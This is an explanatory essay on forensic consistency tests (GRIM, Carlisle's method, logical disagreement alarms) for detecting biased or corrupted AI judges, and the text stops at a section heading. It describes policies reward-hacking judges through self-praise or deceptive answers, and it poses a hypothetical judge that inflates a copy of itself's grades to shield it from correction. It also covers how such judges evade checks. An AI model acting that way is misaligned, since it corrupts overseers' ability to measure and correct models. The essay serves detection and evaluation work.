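# Forensic consistency tests for detecting corrupted AI judges

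## Automated judges, how they go wrong, and what a forensic test is

An automated judge, or grader, is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI models. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many tasks, such as writing an essay or answering a medical question, have no answer key that a simple program could check. Judges now assign benchmark scores, select training data, supply the rewards that other models learn from, and help decide whether a new model or prompt is fit for release (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026, *SANE*). A judge that scores wrongly can therefore distort both a model's measured performance and its training.

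Forensic tests for AI judges are based on a method that psychologists and medical statisticians have used to expose fabricated studies. Without knowing the true numbers, these researchers looked for reported figures that an honest study could not have produced, or could have produced only by an extraordinary coincidence. AI judges pose a similar problem because there is no record of an essay's true quality to compare with the score. How well the method works for judges depends on how they produce scores and how those scores go wrong.

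### What a judge does

Most judges are general-purpose language models with a grading instruction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample instructions for the common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads a question and one response, writes out its reasoning and returns a whole number from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two responses to the same question and names the better one, even if both are bad. Either format can include a reference answer, which helps with factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be poor.

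A rubric breaks the grade into separate criteria. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the response tells the reader when to call an ambulance. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the basic step, in which the judge receives the question, the response and a single criterion, and decides whether the response meets it. A program then combines the verdicts into a score. The format matters for forensic tests because it records many yes-or-no decisions, whereas a pointwise judge leaves one number.

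Some developers go further and train a judge to output a single number, which another model then learns to raise. Such a judge is usually called a reward model.

### One round of training

The model that learns from a judge's scores is called the policy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup, which uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation. One round runs as follows.

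1. The policy receives an instruction and writes eight different answers to it.
2. The judge reads each answer separately and gives it a score from 0 to 9. The judge actually assigns a probability to every possible score, and Liu and colleagues use the average that those probabilities imply. A judge that puts 70% on a 6 and 30% on a 7 thus gives 6.3.
3. The training program subtracts the mean of the eight scores from each score and divides the result by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread.
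4. The program adjusts the policy so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

Suppose the eight scores are 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9. Their mean is 6 and their standard deviation is about 1.4. The answer with a 9 gets a value of about +2.1, the answer with a 4 gets about −1.4, and the three answers with a 6 get zero and don't affect the update. The updated policy then writes new answers, which the same judge scores. This feedback loop repeats up to 1,200 times in this study.

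A judge that gives every answer one point too many does no harm here, because the mean that step 3 subtracts also rises by one point (as long as no score hits the ceiling). An error distorts training when it affects some of the eight answers more than others. If the answer that scored 9 deserved a 6 and got its extra points for praising itself, the strongest push in the round is towards self-praise.

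Developers often use the same model as a judge in both training and testing. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for writing rubrics automatically, reports training a policy on 1,204 health questions and testing it on 500 new ones. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite checked the answers against the rubric items in both stages. Experts wrote the test rubrics, which guards against a poor rubric, but a consistent error in Gemini's checking could still raise both the training and test scores.

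### The parts of a score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three terms:

score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is the grade the answer deserves under the stated criterion. Bias is whatever the judge adds to or subtracts from that grade because of features the criterion does not reward, such as length or a flattering tone. Noise is random variation that averages out when the judge scores the same answer many times.

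Reward hacking means raising the judge's score without doing the task better. In the same formula, the average bias term rises during training while average true quality stays flat or falls. Liu and colleagues saw this with judges that gave a score without reasoning first. The policy's scores from its own judge kept rising, while its scores from a stronger reference judge began to fall. With judges that reasoned first, scores from the reference judge rose too, but the policies had achieved them by writing deceptive answers, so a second judge's score is only a proxy for true quality.

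A judge's score is the sum of an answer's true quality and the judge's bias, and only the sum is visible. If the quality were two points lower and the bias two points higher, the score would be the same. Separating the two therefore requires information beyond the scores. This can be either a set of known-answer items, whose correct grades people have settled independently of the judge, or a rule about how honest scores must relate to each other.

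### Four faults

Take an answer whose true quality is 6 out of 10.

**Random noise** can make a judge give the same answer a 6, then a 7, then a 5. Scoring the answer several times helps, as does using a panel of judges. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) used the median of several models' scores for each criterion, which reduces the effect of a stray score from one model but doesn't correct an error that most of the panel shares.

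**Consistent bias.** Whenever the answer ends with a sentence praising itself, the judge gives it a 7. Wang and colleagues built such judges deliberately, by adding a fixed bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever the answer had a chosen feature. Depending on the run, the feature was self-praise, particular words, phrases of blessing or a certain layout. Biases also occur without anyone planting them. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew which items each contained. The judge credited 10.4% of the missing items and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Errors this lopsided do not cancel out, so the average score was almost half an item too high.

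**Conditional corruption.** The judge nearly always gives the answer the 6 it deserves, but gives it a 9 if a certain phrase appears in the input or if a low grade would cause the developers to retrain the model being evaluated. Such a judge can look accurate on ordinary test material.

**Deliberate misgrading.** The judge gives a 9 because the wrong grade serves somebody's purpose. A company might tune a judge to favor the company's own product in comparisons, or a model acting as judge might inflate the grades of a copy of itself to protect it from correction. "Deliberate" describes the error's origin, and the error itself can follow either of the two preceding patterns, a steady bias or a lapse under some condition.

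From here on, a corrupted judge is one whose scores depart systematically from the stated criterion, whether by accident or by design. Noise alone does not make a judge corrupted.

### Reliability, consistency and validity

Two of the three terms needed here, reliability and validity, come from measurement theory, which psychologists and political scientists developed to measure abstract qualities such as intelligence or democracy. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI judges, treating random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity. A judge is reliable if it returns the same verdict when someone repeats the question, and valid if its verdicts follow the criterion.

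Consistency lies between the two. A judge is consistent if its verdicts obey some rule that connects them, for example that it should prefer the same answer when the order of the two answers is swapped. A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly reliable but breaks this rule every time. A judge that always picks the longer answer is both reliable and consistent under this rule, even though it ignores quality.

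In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare such an instrument to a thermometer stuck at one reading and measure how close real judges come to it. Seven judges had to decide whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. The researchers edited the claims in two ways, changing either only the style or the correct verdict, and human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. Keeping a verdict after stylistic edits gave little indication that a judge would change it when it should. At a setting where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the stylistic edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

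*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends first checking whether a judge is consistent across different wordings of its instruction, and comparing it with humans only if it passes. Under this method, a reliability coefficient above 0.7 is acceptable and a low one is a sign that the model is unfit to judge. Zhu seems right to object that the coefficient also depends on how much the scored answers differ from one another. In Zhu's experiment, a standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on the set of answers. Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge requires either correct grades for comparison or some deliberate variation in how the judge works, such as rewording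 its instruction.

### What a forensic test is

A forensic test checks numbers against a constraint that an honest process must obey, and the tester does not need the true values. Motulsky's *Book Review* describes the range of such tests in James Heathers's 2025 textbook *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience*. A simple one checks that percentages add up to 100. The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is possible, given whole-number data and the number of participants. *Error detection*, in FORRT's glossary of research methods, adds a check for p-values that do not match the test statistics printed beside them.

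Constraints of this sort are arithmetic, so a number that breaks one is certainly wrong. Other constraints are statistical, and an honest study can break them by bad luck, so the tester has to decide how much bad luck is believable.

Testers can check a judge in the same way. Ludwick and Hsiao give an example for a judge of toxic language. The base text is a neutral account of a neighbourhood energy programme, and the altered text adds one sentence that belittles a residents' association without using swear words. The altered text should not get a lower toxicity score than the base text, apart from a small allowance for noise. A clear drop is a fault in the judge, and the tester can establish it without knowing the correct score for either text.

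### False positives, power and base rates

Two numbers describe how well a test performs. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags, and its power is the share of corrupted cases that it flags. The probability that a flagged judge is corrupted depends on both numbers and on the base rate, which is the share of corrupted judges among all those tested.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 judges are corrupted, and that a test has a power of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%.

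| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted judges | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest judges | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

The test flags about 58 judges, of which about 8 (14%) are corrupted. A judge that passes has a 0.2% chance of being corrupted, down from 1% before the test.

*Evidential Value in ANOVA Results in Favor of Fabrication* (Klaassen, 2013) sets out the general rule, which forensic statisticians use in criminal cases. The odds after the evidence (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the accusation is true, divided by its probability if the accusation is false. Here the likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 16 to 99, which is again a probability of 14%. A second test of equal quality would multiply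 the odds by another 16 and raise the probability to 72%, but only if the two tests err independently.

The base rate can affect the share of flags that are right as much as the test does. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025), a review of forensic methods in psychology, cites surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to research misconduct. At that rate, a quarter of the flags from the test above would be right. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a checklist for clinical trials, cites an estimate that 26% of the trials submitted to one anaesthesia journal were problematic, through misconduct or serious error. At that rate, 85% of the flags would be right. The 1% in the example is only an assumption, and the true rate for judges depends heavily on how large a bias has to be to count as corruption.

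Some real tests are better than the imaginary one. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, a review of ways to monitor clinical trials, describes a method that in some scenarios always flagged the hospital with fabricated data and falsely flagged only 2% of the others. Among the 1,000 judges, even that method would give about 20 false alarms for 10 true ones. Crone and Green report that many forensic tools use very strict thresholds because a false accusation of fraud can gravely harm an innocent scientist. A stricter threshold usually reduces the test's power somewhat.

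Power is also hard to measure in the original field. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against rating their checklist by how well it predicts retractions, because retraction decisions are partly arbitrary and not an objective standard of truth. Researchers who study AI judges can instead plant a bias of known size, as Wang and colleagues did, and count how often a test detects it, although a planted bias may be easier to detect than a natural one.

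### The argument for carrying the tests over

The case for using forensic tests on judges depends on four premises. If all of them hold, a failed test is evidence that a judge is corrupted, even though nobody knows the correct scores.

1. **An honest process obeys a constraint known in advance.** In research the constraint comes from arithmetic or from the laws of random sampling. For a judge, somebody has to state a rule before looking at the scores and be confident that sound grading would satisfy it. This premise keeps the false positive rate low.

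2. **Corruption breaks the constraint.** Klaassen starts from the observation that people are bad at producing random numbers, so that invented data may carry traces of their origin. The counterpart for judges is that misgrading leaves some contradiction or irregularity in the verdicts. A test has power only so far as this is true.

3. **Honest error can be told from corruption.** Crone and Green stress that an anomaly alone is not enough to conclude that misconduct occurred, and Wilkinson and colleagues state that their checklist is no diagnostic test for fraud, because honest error can seldom be ruled out. *A survey of experts to identify methods to detect problematic studies* names some innocent causes of false results: a swap of the treatment and placebo labels, a breakdown of the computer service that assigns patients to groups, a severe mistake in the analysis code. With a judge, the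 tester must separate systematic misgrading from noise and from the occasional misread question. Anyone who alleges intent must also separate a planted bias from an accidental one.

4. **The corrupted process has not adapted to the test.** Crone and Green point out that a fabricator could run the published tools on invented data and edit the numbers until they pass. Wilkinson and colleagues raise the same worry about their own checklist. They expect it to detect and deter many more fake trials than it helps to create, and they ask for research on the point. With judges the adaptation may need no forger, since a developer who selects or trains judges by their results on a known test favours whatever passes it.

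## Impossible values and whole-number arithmetic

Some forensic tests use only arithmetic, because whole numbers can produce only certain averages and standard deviations. They also work on the average of an AI judge's scores, though they reveal little. A closer counterpart uses disagreements between judges, because two judges that give opposite verdicts on an answer cannot both be right.

### The GRIM test

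*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced the best-known of these checks. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. The test applies when every answer is a whole number, such as a rating from 1 to 7. The total is then also a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by the number of participants.

In one of their examples, 52 participants rate how far they believed a story, and the article reports a mean of 6.28.

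1. Multiply the mean by the number of participants: 6.28 × 52 = 326.56.
2. Round the result to the nearest whole number, which gives 327.
3. Divide by the number of participants again and round to two decimals: 327 / 52 = 6.29.
4. Compare this with the reported mean. The two differ, so the reported mean is impossible.

The next total down, 326, gives 6.27. No set of 52 whole-number ratings has a mean that rounds to 6.28.

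The test works only for small samples. A mean with two decimals can end in 100 different ways, and 52 participants can produce only 52 of them. With 100 participants every ending is possible and the test has nothing to catch. If the measure averages several questions, each question makes the possible values finer. The general condition is

N × L < 10^D

where N is the number of participants, L the number of questions averaged and D the number of decimals reported. Take 21 participants who answer three questions each, with a reported mean of 3.77. The product is 63, so the test applies, and the mean is impossible because 237 / 63 rounds to 3.76 and 238 / 63 to 3.78. Five questions and 25 participants make 125, which is too many. Percentages allow larger samples. A percentage with one decimal is a proportion with three, so the limit rises to 1,000 participants.

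The test's power depends on the same numbers. A wrong mean that ends in two random digits has about an N / 100 chance of passing, so with 75 participants, about three in four wrong means pass. The test is more likely to catch at least one when an article contains several wrong means. Brown and Heathers calculate that six would all pass only 17.8% of the time.

### What caused the impossible means

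Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. They discarded 189, mostly because the articles had no suitable data or their samples were too large. Of the remaining 71 articles, 36 contained at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several.

They then asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems. Nine authors supplied data or enough detail to check the figures. All nine articles contained a reporting error, and eight had inconsistencies of the kind GRIM detects. Five authors refused, two never replied, one could not be reached, and four agreed to help but did not.

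The causes in the nine cases were mundane. One author's spreadsheet formula selected the wrong cells, so it treated one group's mean and standard deviation as data from participants in the other group. Several authors had excluded participants from the analysis but still counted them in the reported sample size. Others had missing answers or had copied numbers incorrectly. One flag was a false positive because Brown and Heathers had mistaken an average of several questions for a single question. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) collects further misuses from journal debates and from PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers. The test's result is certain only if the answers were whole numbers and the tester knows the true sample size.

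These nine cases came from authors who were willing to share their data, so they are weak evidence about the other twelve. Brown and Heathers offer one way to distinguish a typing error from a more serious problem. Suppose two groups of 44 people have means of 5.36 and 4.77, which gives a t-statistic (a standard measure of the difference between groups) of 2.31. If the researcher mistypes 5.36 as 5.63, GRIM flags the mean. A reader who recalculates the t-statistic from the printed means then gets 3.36, while the article still reports 2.31. This mismatch suggests that the error was made after the analysis. If the printed t-statistic agrees with the impossible mean, such a typing error is unlikely, because somebody apparently calculated the statistic from a mean that no data could have produced.

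The GRIM paper also describes a hypothetical fraud that the test can catch. A researcher has two groups of 28 and 27 people with means of 4.79 and 4.27, and the difference is not significant. The researcher adds 0.40 to the first mean and subtracts 0.40 from the second. The new means, 5.19 and 3.87, differ significantly, but both are impossible for groups of those sizes. GRIM catches this because the researcher changed the means without changing the underlying answers. It would not catch someone who changed individual answers and let the software calculate new means.

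### Standard deviations and reconstructed data

GRIMMER extends the GRIM test to standard deviations (SDs). According to Allard, Jordan Anaya devised it a few months after GRIM appeared. Allard later published the version that current software uses. One such software package is scrutiny. According to its guide, *GRIMMER basics*, the mean must first pass GRIM. The SD must then be achievable with whole numbers that add up to a total that the mean allows.

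The check relies on the sum of the squared answers, which must also be a whole number. A reader can recover it from the reported figures:

sum of squares = (N − 1) × SD² + (total)² / N

Suppose ten people answer a question and the mean is 3.50, so the total is 35. If the reported SD is 1.20, the unrounded value lies between 1.195 and 1.205. The formula then puts the sum of the squared answers between 135.35 and 135.57. No whole number falls in that range, so the SD is impossible.

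A reported SD of 1.22 fails for a different reason. The only whole-number sum of squares it allows is 136, which is even. Squaring a whole number doesn't change whether it is odd or even, so scores with an odd total, here 35, must have an odd sum of squares. The nearest possible SDs are 1.18 and 1.27.

McKay and Carter (2023), in *A critical re-analysis of six implicit learning papers*, used GRIMMER and simple deduction to find impossible statistics in four of the six articles. They also found that the reported differences between groups often exceeded 100 standard deviations, while the largest difference in a million simulated experiments with a true difference of 3 was 6.6. This second result shows that the data are improbable rather than impossible, but the gap is so wide that the distinction hardly matters.

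SPRITE is another technique, for rebuilding data from their mean and SD. It starts with any set of answers that has the right mean, then adjusts them until the SD is also right. For ten answers with a mean of 3.50 and an SD of 1.18, it might start with five 3s and five 4s, which have an SD of 0.53. Raising one answer by a point and lowering another by a point does not change the mean. Changing a 4 to a 5 and a 3 to a 2 raises the SD to 0.85, and doing so again raises it to 1.08. Changing one more 4 to a 5 and another 4 to a 3 brings it to 1.18, and the answers are now 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Different changes can lead to different datasets, so a program repeats the search many times. CLOSURE, a later tool, finds every possible dataset but can take much longer.

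Reconstruction can expose errors that the simpler tests miss, because it takes the ends of the scale into account. Suppose 20 people answer on a scale from 1 to 5, with a reported mean of 1.50 and an SD of 1.50. Both numbers pass GRIM and GRIMMER. But a mean so close to the bottom of the scale leaves little room for high answers. The most spread-out answers with that mean are seventeen 1s, one 3 and two 5s, and their SD is only 1.28. A successful reconstruction shows that the reported numbers are possible, but the real answers may have been quite different.

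### GRIM applied to a judge's scores

Suppose a developer reports that a judge gave whole-number scores to 40 answers and that the average was 7.31. A total of 292 gives 7.30 and a total of 293 gives 7.325, so the report is wrong. Perhaps the judge returned no usable score for one answer and the developer averaged the other 39, since 285 / 39 rounds to 7.31. Somebody may also have mistyped the average or made it up.

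GRIM can show that a report misstates a judge's scores, but it cannot detect misgrading. If a biased judge adds one point to each of the 40 scores, the total rises from 292 to 332 and the average from 7.30 to 8.30, which is just as possible. Even a judge that scores at random produces a whole-number total, so it also passes the test.

GRIM's use with judges is narrow for other reasons too. Norman (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges over 118 runs, or roughly 4,600 per run. With that many scores, every two-decimal average is possible. GRIM also does not apply to judges that report a probability-weighted average, like those in the training runs of Liu and colleagues, because their scores are not whole numbers. It works better on pass rates. A judge that checks 500 answers can only produce multiples of 0.2%, so a reported pass rate of 71.3% is impossible. Anyone who has the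 individual scores can recalculate the average, so GRIM is mainly useful to outsiders who have only a published table.

### Disagreement without an answer key

Verdicts from two or more judges are more informative than verdicts from one. Suppose two judges each mark the same 50 answers as pass or fail, and they disagree on 30. Every answer has one correct verdict, so exactly one judge is wrong in each disagreement. The two judges therefore make at least 30 errors between them, and more if they are ever wrong together. At least one judge must then make 15 or more errors, so it is right on at most 35 of the 50 answers, or 70%.

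In general, if two judges disagree on a share d of the answers, the less accurate one is right on at most 1 − d/2 of them. A developer who requires 75% accuracy from both judges in the example can tell, without reading any answers, that at least one falls short.

The calculation doesn't show which judge is at fault. If judge A is right every time, judge B is right on 20 of the 50 answers, or 40%. The reverse is also possible, or both judges could be right on 70% of the answers.

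In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) turns this reasoning into a general method. The user states how accurate every judge must be, and a program checks whether any possible answer key would let all the judges meet that requirement. If none would, at least one judge has failed the requirement, and the alarm goes off. Corrada-Emmanuel writes that the method has no false positives, which is logically true provided that each item has a correct verdict and the program's arithmetic is correct.

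### Alarms that use only the totals

The published alarms use less information than the 50-answer example. They use only the number of times each judge gave each verdict, not which answers received it. They also set a separate requirement for each verdict, for example that a judge must recognise more than half of the good answers and more than half of the bad ones. This rules out a judge that passes everything, which would be 90% accurate on a set where 90% of the answers deserve to pass.

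*Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers*, part of the guide to Corrada-Emmanuel's NTQR software, gives an example with ten items and two labels, a and b. One judge answers a twice and b eight times, and the other does the opposite. The alarm goes off if no answer key would let both judges get more than half of the items with each label right. The first judge answers a only twice, so it can get more than half of the true a's right only if there are at most three. Likewise, the second judge answers b only twice, so there can be at most three true b's. That accounts for at most six of the ten items, so the alarm goes off. If the second judge instead answers a three times and b seven times, there is no alarm, because both judges could meet the requirement with a key of three a's and seven b's.

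Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) applied the method to real judges in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*. Claude Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo checked 281 answers that PaLM 2 had given to arithmetic problems. Mistral marked only 27 answers as wrong, so it could have caught more than half of the wrong answers only if there were at most 53 of them. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 as right, so it could have recognized more than half of the right answers only if there were at most 93. Together these limits allow only 146 answers, so Mistral must have missed at least half of the wrong answers, or GPT-4 Turbo at least half of the right ones, or both.

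The correct verdicts were known in this experiment, and they show that both judges had failed. Mistral caught 26 of the 237 wrong answers (11%), and GPT-4 Turbo recognised 21 of the 44 right ones (48%). Both models are old, but the logic does not depend on how good they were.

The alarm can miss a bad judge, depending on which other judge the tester pairs it with. In the same experiment, pairing Mistral with Claude set off no alarm, even though Mistral was still missing 89% of the wrong answers. Claude had marked 146 answers as wrong and 135 as right. The judges' totals allowed for an answer key that marked 53 answers as wrong, which would have put both judges above 50% accuracy on each label.

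Using only the totals also discards evidence. In the 50-answer example, each judge might have passed 25 answers. Both would then appear perfect under an answer key with 25 passes, even though they contradicted each other 30 times. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges this and gives further equations for pairs of verdicts on the same item. NTQR's *Logic tools to make your AI safer* describes a faster way to calculate the alarms that takes less than a second, and warns that the software is for research and education only.

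### A demonstration that fails

The main example in *No-Knowledge Alarms* uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark on which people and models compare pairs of chatbot answers. A grader can prefer answer a, prefer answer b or call a tie. The two graders were GPT-4 and a panel of MT-Bench's creators, whose votes Corrada-Emmanuel combined into one verdict per comparison.

The panel chose *a* 5 times, *b* 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4 chose *a* 4 times, *b* 18 times and a tie 3 times. The paper's captions and text differ on which grader gave which totals, so the assignment here follows an item-by-item list that Corrada-Emmanuel published a month later. The paper claims that no answer key puts both graders above 50% on all three labels, and that the alarm therefore goes off.

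The claim is false. The paper's own counts of how the two graders' verdicts coincided are enough to build a key that meets the requirement:

| Panel's verdict | GPT-4's verdict | Comparisons | Correct verdict under this key |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 3 | a |
| tie | a | 1 | a |
| a | b | 2 | b |
| b | b | 10 | b |
| tie | b | 4 | b |
| tie | b | 2 | tie |
| tie | tie | 3 | tie |

This key has 4 a's, 16 b's and 5 ties. Both graders are above 50% on every label:

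| | a | b | tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 3 of 4 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| GPT-4 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 16 of 16 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, uses the same 25 comparisons and concludes that any requirement above 46% would set off the alarm. The key above is a counterexample to this too. The paper's item-by-item list differs slightly from its totals, giving GPT-4 five a's and two ties, but the conclusion also fails on the list. With a key of 5 a's, 17 b's and 3 ties, the lowest score for either grader on any label is 53%.

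The correct threshold is two-thirds. GPT-4 chose a only four times, so it can be right on at least two-thirds of the true a's only if there are six or fewer. The panel's ten b's allow up to 15 true b's, and GPT-4's three ties allow up to four true ties. These limits add up to 25. Any stricter threshold lowers them to at most 5, 14 and 4, which add up to 23, so no answer key for 25 comparisons can satisfy it.

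The corrected example is a case of low power, because a correctly calculated alarm would not have gone off even though neither grader was above 50% on every label. Measured against the votes of human experts, the panel was right on 25% of the a's, 64% of the b's and 57% of the ties. GPT-4 was right on 50%, 86% and 14%, respectively.

Another difficulty with the example is that the alarm assumes a correct verdict exists. Human experts agreed with one another on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons. If two chatbot answers are good in different ways, graders can disagree without either being wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that an alarm may indicate a fault in the test itself, and proposes applying the method to the human experts. By the formula above, if two experts disagree on 20% of the items, at least one of them is at most 90% accurate, whatever the answer key. Researchers who build a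 key from expert votes could report this kind of limit alongside the agreement rate.

### Why agreement proves little

Judges that agree on every item can never trigger the alarm, because their shared verdicts are a possible answer key under which every judge is perfect. If the verdicts are pass/fail, the opposite key is also possible, and it would make every judge wrong on every item. It is impossible to tell from the verdicts alone which key is closer to the truth.

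NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs* describes a real case in which Gemini Pro, a Mistral model and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same kind of arithmetic answers, again 281 of them. Gemini and Mistral gave the same verdict on 231 answers (82%), but on 192 of those, both passed a flawed answer. Gemini caught only 9% of the flawed answers and Mistral 11%.

Neither form of the alarm would have exposed Gemini and Mistral, which were right on 21% and 25% of the answers. Each judge marked 27 answers as flawed and 254 as sound, so the totals fit an answer key under which both are perfect. Comparing their verdicts item by item gives 50 disagreements, which shows only that the worse judge was at most 91% accurate.

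Adding GPT-4 Turbo and taking a majority vote would not have helped much. GPT-4 Turbo caught 89% of the flawed answers, but the other two usually outvoted it, and the majority verdict was right on only 30% of the answers. A developer who treated that verdict as correct would also have wrongly concluded that Mistral was above 50% on both labels.

Gemini and Mistral agreed so often because both passed about 90% of the answers. Two judges that each passed 90% at random would agree on about 82% of them, almost exactly as often as these two did. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa for Gemini and Mistral is −0.02.

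Norman argues that developers who validate judges usually report raw agreement, which overstates how well the judges can tell good answers from bad. On MT-Bench, correcting for chance lowered agreement for every judge, by 33 to 41 percentage points. Kappa, which makes this correction, is better to report, but it cannot separate shared skill from shared bias. Two judges that both reward length will have a high kappa because they agree far more often than they would by chance.

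The tester can learn more from agreement if the judges err independently, meaning that one judge's mistake on an answer makes another's no more or less likely. Under that assumption, two judges agree more often than chance only because both respond to the quality of the answers. The tester can then calculate the accuracy of each of three judges from how far each pair's agreement exceeds chance. The calculation always gives two mirror-image solutions, and the tester needs outside knowledge to choose between them.

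On the 281 answers, this method came much closer to the true figures than majority voting did. It estimated that Gemini caught 8% of the flawed answers (the true figure was 9%), Mistral 13% (11%) and GPT-4 Turbo 93% (89%). It also estimated that Mistral recognised 104% of the sound answers. Corrada-Emmanuel regards such impossible values as a strength, since they show the tester that the judges did not err independently. This check is rather sensitive, since it produced an impossible value even though the dependence between these judges was very small.

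The test can also fail when the dependence is large. Suppose three judges ignore quality and reward length, each with its own random errors. Those errors are independent given an answer's length, so the equations fit and may produce no impossible values. The method then gives a plausible accuracy for each judge, but that accuracy measures how well the judge tells long answers from short ones.

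## Groups too alike or too different to be random

Numbers can pass every arithmetic check and still be very improbable. To measure how improbable they are, a tester has to know what chance alone would have produced, and in most research nobody knows that. Randomised trials are an exception because researchers assign patients to groups at random, so any differences between the groups before treatment are due to chance. John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist, used this to expose one of the most prolific fabricators in medicine. A tester can create the same conditions for an AI judge by attaching meaningless labels to answers at random.

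### How much random groups differ

Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 patients to a drug and 100 to a placebo, and that the patients' ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. The average ages of the two groups will differ a little. The standard error gives the typical size of the difference:

standard error = SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 10 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 1.4 years

About 95% of random assignments put the two averages less than 2.8 years apart, and only about 6% put them within 0.1 years of each other.

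The p-value of such a difference is the share of random assignments that would produce a difference at least as large. It is near 0 for very different groups and near 1 for nearly identical ones. Among honestly randomized trials, 3% have differences in the largest 3%, so 3% have a p-value of 0.03 or less. The same holds for any other percentage, so the p-values of these trials are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This applies to differences measured before treatment, when the drug cannot have had an effect. After treatment, the p-values may bunch near 0 because the drug works.

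People who fabricate a clinical trial want the groups to look comparable, so they give them similar averages for age, weight and blood pressure. Each pair of averages looks believable, but chance rarely produces a long run of close matches.

### Carlisle's method

The first table in a trial report usually describes the groups before treatment. Carlisle's method reduces this baseline table to one probability.

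1. Calculate a p-value for each measured variable from the printed means, standard deviations and group sizes. Carlisle does this in two or three ways, including simulation, and keeps the result closest to 0.5, which is the least suspicious.
2. Convert each p-value to a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it.
3. Add the z-scores and divide by the square root of their number. This is known as Stouffer's method.
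4. Convert the result back to a probability.

Nick Brown (2017), in *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs*, gives some small examples. Two groups of 100 people have mean ages of 43.31 and 42.74, with standard deviations of 8.71 and 8.52. The p-value is 0.64, which is unremarkable. Now take a trial with five baseline variables:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
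| p-value | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| z-score | 1.645 | 0.994 | −0.176 | 0.674 | 1.405 |

The z-scores add up to 4.542, and dividing by √5 gives 2.03. Only 2.1% of honest trials would have groups this alike. Brown warns that accusing people at this threshold would make many innocent researchers unhappy. With five more p-values between 0.78 and 0.87, the probability falls to 0.18%. If the original five p-values were instead 0.05, 0.16, 0.57, 0.25 and 0.08, the groups would be too different by exactly the same degree.

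### The Fujii case

*Can we trust the data?* (Carlisle, 2024) recounts how the method came about. For a review of drugs against nausea after surgery, Carlisle had collected 737 trials, 68 of them by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. The side effects in Fujii's trials were oddly uniform across groups. In one example, 3 of 40 patients had a headache after the placebo, and so did 3 of 40 in each of two drug groups. Peter Kranke and colleagues had pointed out this pattern in a 2000 letter, but nobody investigated. When the review appeared in 2006, its publisher's lawyers feared litigation and wanted Fujii's trials kept in the main analysis, although leaving them out changed the apparent effect of one drug.

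In 2010 Carlisle urged the editor of the journal *Anaesthesia* to investigate Fujii's trials, and the editor suggested that Carlisle do it. Carlisle's analysis, published in 2012, compared the baseline p-values in those trials with an even spread. He calculated that chance would produce a mismatch as large as the one he found less than once in 10³³ analyses. Fujii's university dismissed him, and journals have retracted 172 of his papers.

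The evidence was so strong partly because Carlisle could pool many trials by one author, whereas a single table is seldom conclusive. In 2016 researchers used a variant of the method on another large body of work by one person, the papers of the Japanese bone researcher Yoshihiro Sato.

### The study of 5,087 trials

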